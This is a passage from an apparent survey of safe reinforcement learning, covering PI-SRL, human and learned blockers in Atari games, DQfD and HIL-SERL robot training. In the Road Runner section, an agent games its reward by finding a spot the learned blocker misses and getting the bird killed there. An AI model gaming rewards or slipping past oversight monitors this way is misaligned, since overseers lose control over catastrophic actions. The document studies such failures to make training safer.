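| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −18.01 × 10⁷ | −36,020 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −7.57 × 10⁷ | −15,140 | Some |
| Evolutionary algorithm | −7.13 × 10⁷ | −14,260 | More than PI-SRL |

With σ = 0.0009, PI-SRL reduced the clone's penalty by 58% without any crashes. García and Fernández call these results weak, but the average penalty was less than half the controller's, even including the early episodes, when PI-SRL had learned little. Ten times as much noise reduced the penalty by a further 58% but caused some crashes. The extra reward may be worth the crashes in a simulator, but the lower setting looks like the obvious choice with a single real helicopter.

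The evolutionary algorithm scored about 6% better than PI-SRL at σ = 0.009 but crashed significantly more often. All its crashes came early in learning, whereas PI-SRL's came later. PI-SRL adds noise of the same width throughout learning, so some risk remains even when the policy is good. García and Fernández suggest adjusting σ during learning, with more noise when the known states are far from danger and less when they are close.

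The extra reward came at much greater risk in the parking task. The car earns up to 10 points for parking in the centre of the garage, and loses 0.1 for each step and 1 for hitting something. The controller averages 4.75 points per trial. With σ = 0.0009, the car never hit anything in 500 trials, but it hardly improved on the controller. The best total, 3,053 points, came at σ = 0.09, or about 4 degrees of steering. That total averages 6.1 points per trial, 29% more than the controller, but the car had a mean of 78.8 collisions, roughly one for every six trials. At σ = 0.9, the car collided more often and earned less reward.

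Judged by reward alone, σ = 0.09 is the best choice because a collision subtracts only one point, but the designer of a real parking system would presumably choose a different value. The shorter paths also pass closer to the obstacle, so in this task the agent has to approach danger to improve.

In the pole task, the agent became safer as it improved, because the reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the centre of the track, which is also the position farthest from failure. At σ = 0.00009, 126 of the 243 failures came in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate fell by about half. García and Fernández conclude that the number of failures depends on how far the known states are from the dangerous ones.

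They also compared PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which learns about risk from its own failures. In the hovering task, that algorithm needed about 3,000 episodes to learn a useful estimate of risk, and crashes became considerably rarer only then. In the company simulation, bankruptcies were too rare for it to learn the risk at all. PI-SRL had no bankruptcies in 100 episodes of that simulation at σ = 9. It earned the most at σ = 90, with a few bankruptcies. (The values of σ are larger here because the company's decisions, such as prices and advertising budgets, are larger numbers.) PI-SRL can identify unfamiliar states from the start because it doesn't need examples of failure.

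### Noisier steering and worse starting policies

García and Fernández define a cloned policy as safe if, starting from any known state, it only reaches other known states and never a harmful one. They also assume that all harmful states are unknown. The paper does not prove that step one satisfies these assumptions about the task and the memory, and two of its experiments show what happens when the assumptions do not hold.

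The first experiment made the car's steering less reliable. The simulator already added random noise to the steering, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment tripled this to 0.3 and set σ to zero, so that PI-SRL added no noise of its own. The car used a memory that had previously produced no collisions, but now it hit the wall repeatedly. With even more steering noise, it collided in every trial.

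Tripling the steering noise to a standard deviation of 0.3 disturbed the car much more than PI-SRL's exploration did. At σ = 0.09, the car's ordinary steering noise and the exploration noise have a combined standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.09²), or about 0.13. The experiment doesn't separate the memory's failures from the controller's, and the controller may have handled the tripled noise no better. Either way, the clone was safe only in conditions similar to those in which the program had made it. Worn steering on a real car could cause the same problem even with σ unchanged.

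The reward rose slightly in this experiment because the unreliable steering carried the car onto new paths, where PI-SRL stored the controller's actions. PI-SRL could not find better actions this way, because it has no information about how the steering distorted the actions it chose. It can learn new actions only from the noise it adds itself.

The second experiment started step two of the hovering task from different policies, all with σ = 0.009. A near-optimal policy that averaged −13,940 did not get worse and seemed to improve slightly. Starting from a poor policy, which crashed occasionally, led to more crashes during learning than starting from the safe clone, but PI-SRL still reached a near-optimal policy. A very poor policy, which crashed in nearly every episode, improved somewhat and then got stuck, after many more crashes.

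The average scores barely reflect how dangerous these starting policies are. The policy that crashed occasionally averaged −91,724, only 8% worse than the safe clone, and the one that crashed almost every time averaged −108,548, 28% worse.

### Distance as a measure of danger

The distance to the nearest stored case is easy to calculate and doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance. But it measures how unfamiliar a state is, and unfamiliar states are often harmless. A helicopter a few metres to one side of its usual position in open air is in no more danger than before, but PI-SRL may still call the controller. Such mistakes mainly slow learning.

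The opposite mistake, treating a familiar state as safe when it is one step away from an accident, is more serious. A car that regularly passes close to a wall will have stored cases there, and PI-SRL will add noise to its steering as it does elsewhere. García and Fernández concede that if the known region borders the dangerous region, the algorithm will often explore dangerous states. They suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error.

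Distance also depends on how the designers scale the measurements. If they use unscaled metres and metres per second, a drift of 1 metre counts the same as an extra 1 metre per second of speed. For the hovering helicopter, that drift is 5% of the crash limit, while the extra speed is 20% of its limit. Rescaling can correct this, but the designers need to know how dangerous each quantity is. García and Fernández used tasks on which Euclidean distance had already worked, and they note that this measure is not particularly suitable for many problems.

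PI-SRL also relies on the assumptions that nearby states have similar best actions and that similar actions in those states have similar effects. Both assumptions can fail near an obstacle. A car slightly left of the obstacle's centre may need to steer left round it, while a car slightly right of centre needs to steer right. Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal (2019), in *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity*, apply what the agent has learned about risk to new states that resemble old ones. Their method also works only if similar states carry similar risks.

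### Calling the controller earlier

The sharp threshold in PI-SRL causes another problem. The controller does nothing until the distance reaches θ, and by then it may be too late to prevent a crash. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the handover gradual. At each step the controller acts with a probability that rises smoothly with the distance d to the nearest stored case:

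p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k/θ)(d − θ + θ/k))).

The parameter k sets how steep the rise is. With θ = 0.3 and k = 6, the controller acts about 12% of the time at a distance of 0.15, 50% at 0.25, 73% at the old threshold of 0.3 and 95% at 0.4. The paper's formula has the opposite sign on θ/k, which would delay the handover. The version here follows the paper's description, in which the term moves the curve towards smaller distances. At k = 12, adding the θ/k shift reduced the average number of unknown states in which the learner explored from 122 to 47 per episode.

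At σ = 0.009, where PI-SRL had crashed, the new method had no crashes in ten runs of 5,000 hovering episodes at k = 1, 3 or 6. At k = 6 it also earned about as much reward as PI-SRL. Calling the controller earlier therefore prevented the crashes at this noise level. If the 50,000 episodes were independent, the true crash rate in this simulator would be below about 1 in 17,000 with 95% confidence. Crashes reappeared at k = 12, where the curve is closer to a sharp threshold. With controllers that themselves crashed, the new method still crashed, but far less often than PI-SRL.

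García and Fernández also found that they could skip the first step. Starting PI-SRL with an empty memory led to similar final performance and a similar number of failures. The controller just chose most of the actions in the early episodes.

Choosing σ and k remains a problem. The two researchers recommend starting with very small values and raising them gradually until the policy is good enough. They acknowledge that tuning by experiment can cause the failures it is supposed to prevent. In their hovering task, a designer could have stopped at k = 6, but the results up to that point would not have shown how close the next setting was to crashing. A designer working with an expensive machine would probably have to stop earlier and accept a lower reward.

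The method has also worked on a real robot. García and Shafie (2020), in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used it to improve the walk of a NAO, a small humanoid, starting from a predefined gait. They report that the robot learned much faster and fell less often than with the other algorithms they tested.

The more recent *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) also uses distance to decide when to hand over control, but it measures how far a simulated walking robot is from one reference posture, standing upright, instead of from a memory of past states. A separate recovery policy takes over beyond a threshold distance that grows during training. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, treats every recorded action as the learner's own choice, so the recovery policy's actions would distort its updates. SafeExplorer therefore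 gives the learner credit or blame only for the actions it chose itself.

On three simulated walkers, training with SafeExplorer led to 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than training with ordinary PPO, with equal or better final reward. These results depend on already having a recovery policy, and the designers still have to choose a distance measure and a limit for each robot. On one of the walkers, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions still ended in a fall.

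## Atari games with a human who blocks catastrophic actions

PI-SRL hands over control in every unfamiliar state because it has no way to distinguish the dangerous ones from the safe ones. A person can often recognize the dangerous ones by looking. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games, with the power to block any action before it took effect. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. The goal was for the agent to learn each game without a single catastrophe.

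Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. This standard is stricter than the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, which permits some harm.

### From the person to the blocker

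At each step the agent proposes an action, and the person lets it through if it is safe. If it is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. The program stores every state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked the action.

The researchers slowed the games down so the person could keep up. They then paused each game and trained a neural network, which they call the blocker, to predict the person's decisions. The network gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the agent can learn the game. Once the blocker was ready, the person left and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

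The agent still receives a penalty for each blocked action, so it learns to propose fewer of them. The penalty exceeded the best total score of any agent trained without oversight by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later reward could make up for it. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could cancel only one ordinary reward.

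### Results in three games

An Atari agent can die millions of times without causing real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophes. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, for 4 to 4.5 hours per game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
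| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (1 per 200 frames) | 1 per 10,000 frames |

The death rate in Road Runner fell by a factor of 50, but the lower rate still adds up to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents played well despite the blocking.

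Saunders and colleagues call all of these catastrophes locally avoidable, because the agent can avert them by changing course at the last moment. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Because the researchers left out catastrophes of that kind, the overseer needed no skill at the games and only had to recognize when a catastrophe was imminent.

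### Why the blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with the same kind of penalties but did not block their actions after the first phase. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them. A shorter version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) charts totals of dozens of catastrophes in Pong and more than 100,000 in Space Invaders, where the penalty was weak.

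The penalties stop working because, once they have taught the agent to avoid an action, its new experience no longer includes examples of that action going badly. Its neural network keeps changing as it learns other things, and if it starts to rate the catastrophic action more highly, no new data correct it. Eventually the agent tries the action again, receives the penalty and learns to avoid it again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found this cycle even in toy problems. They add a second network that predicts imminent catastrophes and lowers the agent's estimates for actions that lead to them. This helps to prevent repeats, but the second network presumably needs some catastrophes to learn from.

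The Pong agent attempted catastrophic actions mainly because of forgetting, rather than bad luck in how it chose its actions. It normally chooses at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, and with the blocker in place it attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game. When Saunders and colleagues made it always take its most probable action, the rate rose to 0.079. When they stopped the network from learning, the rate fell to 0.003 with random choice and to zero when the agent always took its most probable action. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

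The blocker's training ends before it replaces the human, so it does not forget what it learned. It must stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

### Why Road Runner was harder

In Road Runner, a bird earns points by eating seed while a coyote chases it. If the bird dies at a precise moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. Earlier agents had learned this trick, and the researchers hoped that the blocker would prevent this.

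At first the blocker prevented most deaths. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another way to get the bird killed. It moved the bird along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The bird looks different there, which is presumably why the blocker missed the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

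The agent did not need any information about the blocker to find gaps in it. It tried actions partly at random, and the learning algorithm reinforced whatever earned points. Given enough time, this process tends to find any gap that leads to a higher score.

The Pong blocker, however, stopped every attempt by an agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It also worked on agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm. The paddle enters the zone in much the same way each time, whereas the bird can die in many different places.

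The replacement actions may also have mattered. In Pong the blocker always substituted "up", and in Space Invaders it removed the shot from whatever action the agent had chosen. These substitutes are reliably safe. Road Runner has no obvious safe move, so the program made the agent choose again. The program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so a dangerous action could still get through if every available action was dangerous.

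### How much labour the blocker needs

The researchers estimate the overseer's time, C, with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophe examples that the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The total is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

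The human spends most of this time watching safe actions, so training the blocker takes longer when the agent is more careful. Pong took little time because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

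Dangers that appear late in a game have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a designer might want to prevent every fall from a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that agents of the time could take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. People need at least 0.1 seconds per observation, which adds up to nearly a year of eight-hour days. The researchers conclude that the scheme as they built it would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

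They had already needed a workaround in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left, and after the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. Waiting for it to reach the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games in the centre or on the right. With this change, the overseer labelled about 40,000 frames in 4 hours. Overseeing the full 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours, according to Saunders and colleagues. (The two figures agree if the overseer judged only every fourth frame, which is how often this agent chose an action.)

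Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the labour. A blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower N, and overseers who explain what makes an action catastrophic might lower it too. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early would lower ρ. Agents that learn faster would reach new dangers sooner, but they might also learn to avoid them sooner, and then ρ would rise again. The researchers also suggest giving the agent a model of its environment, so it could predict a catastrophe without first causing one.

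### Blocking with a learned model

These estimates apply to the agents and classifiers of 2017. Later researchers took up the idea of using a model. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used two small grid worlds in which an agent must reach a goal without entering fire or water. A person blocked bad moves for up to 1,000 steps while the agent learned a model and planned with it. A blocker then took over from the person, and an ordinary learning algorithm continued from the planner's successful runs. During training, the agent entered fire 7 times and water 22 times. With the ordinary algorithm and a blocker but without the planner, it entered fire 54 times and water 157 times.

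Much of this improvement came from faster learning. Even without a blocker, the agent that started with a model entered fire 49 times and water 100 times, compared with 162 and 188 for the ordinary agent. The blockers performed much better in tests than in use. After 1,000 steps of human labels, the blocker for the water task caught every catastrophic move in a held-out test set, but 22 catastrophes still occurred afterward. Prakash and colleagues note that a blocker may fail in states the agent has never encountered, which a test set drawn from early training would not reveal.

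*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses catastrophes that an agent cannot avert at the last moment. Before each action, the program uses learned models to predict several steps ahead, and a group of blockers estimates the danger at each step. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner chooses a safer action.

In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the agent must slide a puck to a target without touching an obstacle. The puck can move at up to 0.025 units per step but can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so at full speed it needs 13 steps to stop. A blocker that checks only the next step will intervene too late. Their version of the 2017 scheme could not effectively protect the puck, while their own method had almost no catastrophes. Both methods worked when the puck could stop immediately.

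Labelling also became easier for the overseers, who marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe while the model determined how early to brake. This reduced the time per label to about 0.1 seconds. Xu and colleagues lowered ρ by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and by withholding the penalty for hitting it, which kept the agent from quickly learning to stay away. Labelling took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a four-legged walker. This approach suits a simulator, where collisions do no damage. The designers also have to know roughly how far ahead to look, and the model has to be accurate near the danger.

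### Demonstrations first, then interventions

An agent that starts competent needs fewer interventions than one that starts at random. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person first flew several landings with a joystick, and the program trained a policy to imitate these landings. The drone then flew itself while the person watched and took over whenever it went wrong. The program added these corrections to the demonstrations and retrained the policy within the same session.

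The corrections show the drone how to recover from its own mistakes, much as the demonstrator's labels do in DAgger, but here the person takes control in time to prevent a crash. In the Atari scheme, the person's decisions mainly teach the agent what to avoid.

Four people trained drones in this way. After 10 demonstrations and 10 episodes with interventions, the drones landed successfully 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% after 20 demonstrations alone. The combined method used 38% fewer recorded human actions in this comparison and 32% fewer on average across all training lengths. It used about 1,575 actions in total, or two and a half minutes of flying at 10.5 actions per second. Interventions alone did worst because the drone started with a random policy and took much longer to develop stable behaviour.

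The 14-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the study had only four participants. Goecks and colleagues also measured successful landings, not accidents during training, so their evidence is stronger for the method's efficiency than for its safety. The method needed less data, but a person still had to watch the drone at all times. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) later added a reinforcement learning stage and reports that the combination learned faster than leading algorithms.

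### Noticing the danger in time

A person who blocks actions has to recognise a catastrophe before it happens. Saunders and colleagues accept that this rules out inherently fast tasks. Slowing down a task may help, as it did with the Atari games, but it can also make learning take too long. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders adds that even the safety driver of a self-driving car may not detect a problem in time. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) also point to fatigue, delay and cost as limits on human supervision of robots.

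If an overseer misses one attempted catastrophe in a thousand, the chance of missing at least one of the 120 in the Pong experiment is about 11%. If a more complex danger requires 10,000 examples, the overseer will miss about ten. An agent that seeks out catastrophes reduces the hours of watching but not this risk, because the overseer still has to block the same number of attempts.

The objection is much weaker when an action can wait. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a program could hold back any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state until a person has examined the action. A reviewer could check a chatbot's reply before a user sees it, but a helicopter cannot hover safely while someone considers its next control movement. Saunders and colleagues also argue that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. This seems right, and it means overseers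 need less expertise, but they still have to react quickly when an action can't wait.

The 2017 paper also proposes that the person could rest while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it approaches somewhere new, such as another room in Montezuma's Revenge. For this to be safe, the program that calls the person back must never miss a new danger. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), no one has shown that either human judgement or a learned rule for requesting help detects every unsafe state. On physical robots, *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a learned program decide when to intervene but keeps human takeover as a backstop.

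Other researchers remove the time pressure by asking people to judge simulated events. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), people give feedback on events in a simulator that the program has learned from recordings. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as reinforcement learning agents typically do. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues have a person drive for a few minutes in a learned simulator of a racing game, where leaving the road does no harm. The person then compares pairs of short clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice, much as the 2017 paper had suggested. These reasons made the agent safer in the respects that people named, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of its safety.

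People can take as long as they like over such comparisons, but they must be able to recognise an unsafe state. The simulator must also depict dangerous events accurately, which may be difficult if the recordings contain few of them.

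## Robots that learn from demonstrations and human takeovers

An agent that starts from demonstrations can lose what it learned once it begins to learn from reward. Researchers who train physical robots therefore often keep the demonstrations in the training data throughout. Many also let a person take over when the robot makes a mistake, and train on those corrections.

### Demonstrations that stay in the training data

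Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) developed an early version of this approach in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. They had in mind systems such as data centres and self-driving vehicles, which often lack an accurate simulator but have records of how an earlier controller ran them. An agent on such a system has to perform reasonably well from its first action.

Their algorithm, DQfD, is a form of Q-learning. It estimates the return that will follow each action a in each state s, a number with the symbol Q(s, a). After a step that earns reward r and leads to the state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

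r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The program stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains a neural network on samples from it.

A recording contains only the actions that the demonstrator chose. The network's estimates for other actions are arbitrary, and the maximum in the update rule tends to select the ones that are too high. Suppose a robot arm is holding a glass just above a table, and the demonstrator lowers it slowly. The network's estimates are 5.0 for lowering the glass, 4.6 for holding still and 6.0 for letting go. The 6.0 has no basis, because nobody has let go in this state, but an agent that chose the action with the highest estimate would drop the glass. The error also affects training on the preceding step. With γ = 0.99 and no reward on the way, that step's target is 0.99 × 6.0 = 5.94, instead of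 the 4.95 that the demonstrated action would give.

DQfD corrects this with an additional training loss, which it applies to the demonstrated steps:

max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l(a_E, a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. In the example, the three sums in the brackets are 5.0, 5.4 and 6.8, so the loss is 6.8 − 5.0 = 1.8. Training reduces the loss by decreasing the estimate for letting go and increasing the estimate for lowering the glass. If the estimate for letting go falls to 4.0 and nothing else changes, holding still has the highest sum, and the loss is still 0.4. The loss reaches zero once the estimate for every other action is at least 0.8 below the estimate for the demonstrated one, for instance with 5.4 for lowering the glass, 4.6 for holding still and 4.0 for letting go.

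The margin is the same whether an action breaks the glass or only wastes a second. The loss also acts directly only in states the demonstrator visited. In other states, the estimates depend on how the network generalises, so a harmful action can still receive a high estimate.

Before the agent takes its first action, DQfD trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates, combining the margin loss with ordinary Q-learning. It then adds the agent's own experience to the buffer. When the buffer is full, it overwrites the oldest of this experience but never the demonstrations. It applies the margin loss only to the demonstrations, so the agent can still learn that another action is better.

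Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using 3 to 12 recorded playthroughs of each by a human player. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than a similar algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of the games, and the other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games, while imitation alone did worse than the player in every game. They measured only scores, so the results don't show how many harmful actions the demonstrations prevented. The agent also acted at random on 1% of its steps.

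### How reinforcement learning can undo a good start

Keeping the demonstrations permanently mattered. On the two games where Hester and colleagues compared methods, DQfD did better than an algorithm that began with a buffer full of demonstrations but did not keep them. They warn that naive ways of combining demonstrations with rewards can be disastrous, and argue that their mix of losses prevents the switch to reinforcement learning from destroying what the network has learned.

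A robot can lose the demonstrated skill if reinforcement learning starts with a cloned policy and an untrained value network. Behavioural cloning produces a policy but no estimates of how good each action is. The first reinforcement learning updates then move the policy towards whatever actions the untrained network happens to assign high values, and the policy may deteriorate before the estimates become useful.

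Estimates that are right on average can cause the same trouble. If ten actions are all worth 5, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate is therefore usually picking one it overrates. (A search for the best policy in a learned model, as in the helicopter project, has the same bias.) The agent discovers the error by trying the action. In a game it loses a few points, but a robot that overrates pressing harder may break a connector before it can correct the estimate.

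DQfD reduces overestimation bias by choosing the best action with one network and estimating its value with another. Later methods keep a fixed share of demonstrations in every training batch, or penalize the policy for deviating from the demonstrated actions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the actions a person took to shape its value estimates. Its experiments on five tasks with a real robot arm measured success, human intervention and efficiency, but did not measure unsafe events separately.

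### Assembly work with a person at the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a system called HIL-SERL to train robot arms directly on delicate assembly tasks. Their paper, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, later appeared in *Science Robotics*.

A person first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick, to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. This takes about five minutes. The examples train a classifier to detect from camera images whether the task is complete, generally with more than 95% accuracy. The robot receives a reward only for completing the task, with a small penalty in some tasks for using the gripper. There is no penalty for force or damage, so if the arm scratches a part on the way in and the classifier still classifies the task as complete, the robot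 gets the full reward.

The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer, while the robot's own experience goes into a second buffer. The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It draws half of every training batch from each buffer. In the memory card insertion task, 20 demonstrations of up to 100 steps each contain at most 2,000 steps, while the robot trained for 32,000. Ignoring takeovers, a demonstrated step was therefore at least 16 times as likely as one of the robot's own to appear in a batch late in training.

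While the robot practises, the person watches and takes over with the SpaceMouse when necessary. The program stores the person's steps in both buffers, but it stores the robot's steps before and after the takeover only in the second. Corrections therefore get the same extra weight as demonstrations, and the robot's mistakes remain in the data as examples of what fails. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer and shorter as the policy improves.

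Luo and colleagues also wanted the arm's low-level controller to be safe enough for the robot to explore with random actions. For tasks that involve contact, they used an impedance controller, which makes the arm yield like a spring when it meets resistance, and limited how far the commanded position could run ahead of the actual one. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, for example, the spring force cannot exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy commands. This protection works from the first step of training and does not depend on the person's reactions, but a gentle arm can still drop a part. For the fast tasks, the policy commanded forces directly.

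### What the demonstrations and takeovers achieved

For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which also learns from takeovers but only by imitating them. They gave both methods the same number of training episodes and tried to match the number of takeovers. The table shows some of the results from 100 test attempts per task.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
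|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

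HIL-SERL also assembled an entire IKEA shelf in ten out of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for imitation. Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. Luo and colleagues did not vary the conditions extensively or test the robots in unstructured surroundings, so the failure rate could be much higher in other settings.

The Jenga and flipping tasks were exceptions in the comparison because they are too fast for human takeovers to be practical. Their imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead.

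Further tests on three tasks removed the takeovers. When the robot had no demonstrations either, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, it succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card, 0% with the dashboard and 100% with the flip. The extra demonstrations couldn't replace the takeovers in the first two tasks, which require precision, probably because they showed few of the awkward positions the robot got into.

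A method that penalizes the policy for departing from 200 demonstrations succeeded only 8%, 18% and 72% of the time on the same three tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the policy ending up much like an imitation policy. HIL-SERL uses the demonstrations heavily as data but does not require the policy to stay near them. This seems to account for much of its speed and for some useful behaviors nobody demonstrated, such as releasing a badly gripped USB plug and picking it up again. It also means that the demonstrations themselves do not limit what the robot may try.

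The study's main measures were success, time per attempt and the share of steps under human control. It did not use collisions, dropped parts or excessive forces as measures. Luo and colleagues point out that the computer they assembled booted up afterwards, which they take as a sign that training had not damaged its delicate components. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one computer.

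The frequency of human takeovers is also a poor measure of how often the robot is in danger. Liu et al. examined three cases in which operators need to step in during HIL-SERL training. The arm may hover around the same spot, faulty value estimates may keep sending it away from its target, or obstacles may be in the way. Only the third case involves a likely collision. A falling takeover rate may therefore mean mostly that the robot wastes less time.

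### What a takeover hides from the learner

HG-DAgger was designed to make DAgger safer. In ordinary DAgger, an expert supplies correct actions without having full control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this can make the system less safe, and that people choose worse actions when their movements seem to take effect late. HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take control and how long to keep it. It also learns a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will perform badly. The paper reports that HG-DAgger performed better than DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulated and real driving.

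A timely takeover prevents an accident, so the training data doesn't include one. Suppose the arm pushes a memory card at a bad angle, and the person takes over and completes the insertion 20 steps later. The buffer now contains a bad push followed by a success. HIL-SERL uses a discount factor of 0.97 for this task, so with a reward of 1 after 20 steps, the return from the bad push is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Without the takeover, the card might have broken, and the return would have been 0.

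Off-policy learning offers some protection, because its updates use the value of what the current policy would do next instead of what the person did next. But the data contain no example of the policy continuing from the same position, so the network has to estimate the outcome from similar actions, and the person's actions there all led to success. Luo and colleagues therefore warn against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, which inflate the value estimates, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable.

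They found that the robot learns faster when the person makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore. This advice is reasonable when the likely mistake is a misaligned plug, but harder to follow when the mistake could injure someone, because the operator would have to let some dangerous situations develop for the robot to learn from them.

Takeovers can also make a policy look better than it is. Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstates the policy's ability, because many of the successes came after a human took over. A fair test therefore has to measure how often the policy succeeds without human help.

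*RLIF* (2023) restores the missing information by giving the agent a negative reward when a takeover begins, much as the Atari scheme penalised every blocked action. The method needs no other reward and can learn even when the person's corrections are far from optimal. But it depends on people taking over for good reasons, since a nervous operator will penalise harmless behaviour. The paper leaves the safety of exploring under supervision to future work.

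In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied a related idea to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. When a person takes over, the program trains the value network to give +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced. Further updates carry these values back to earlier steps without using a reward. The program also trains the policy to imitate the person's actions. Each robot learned from about seven minutes of supervised driving, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes.

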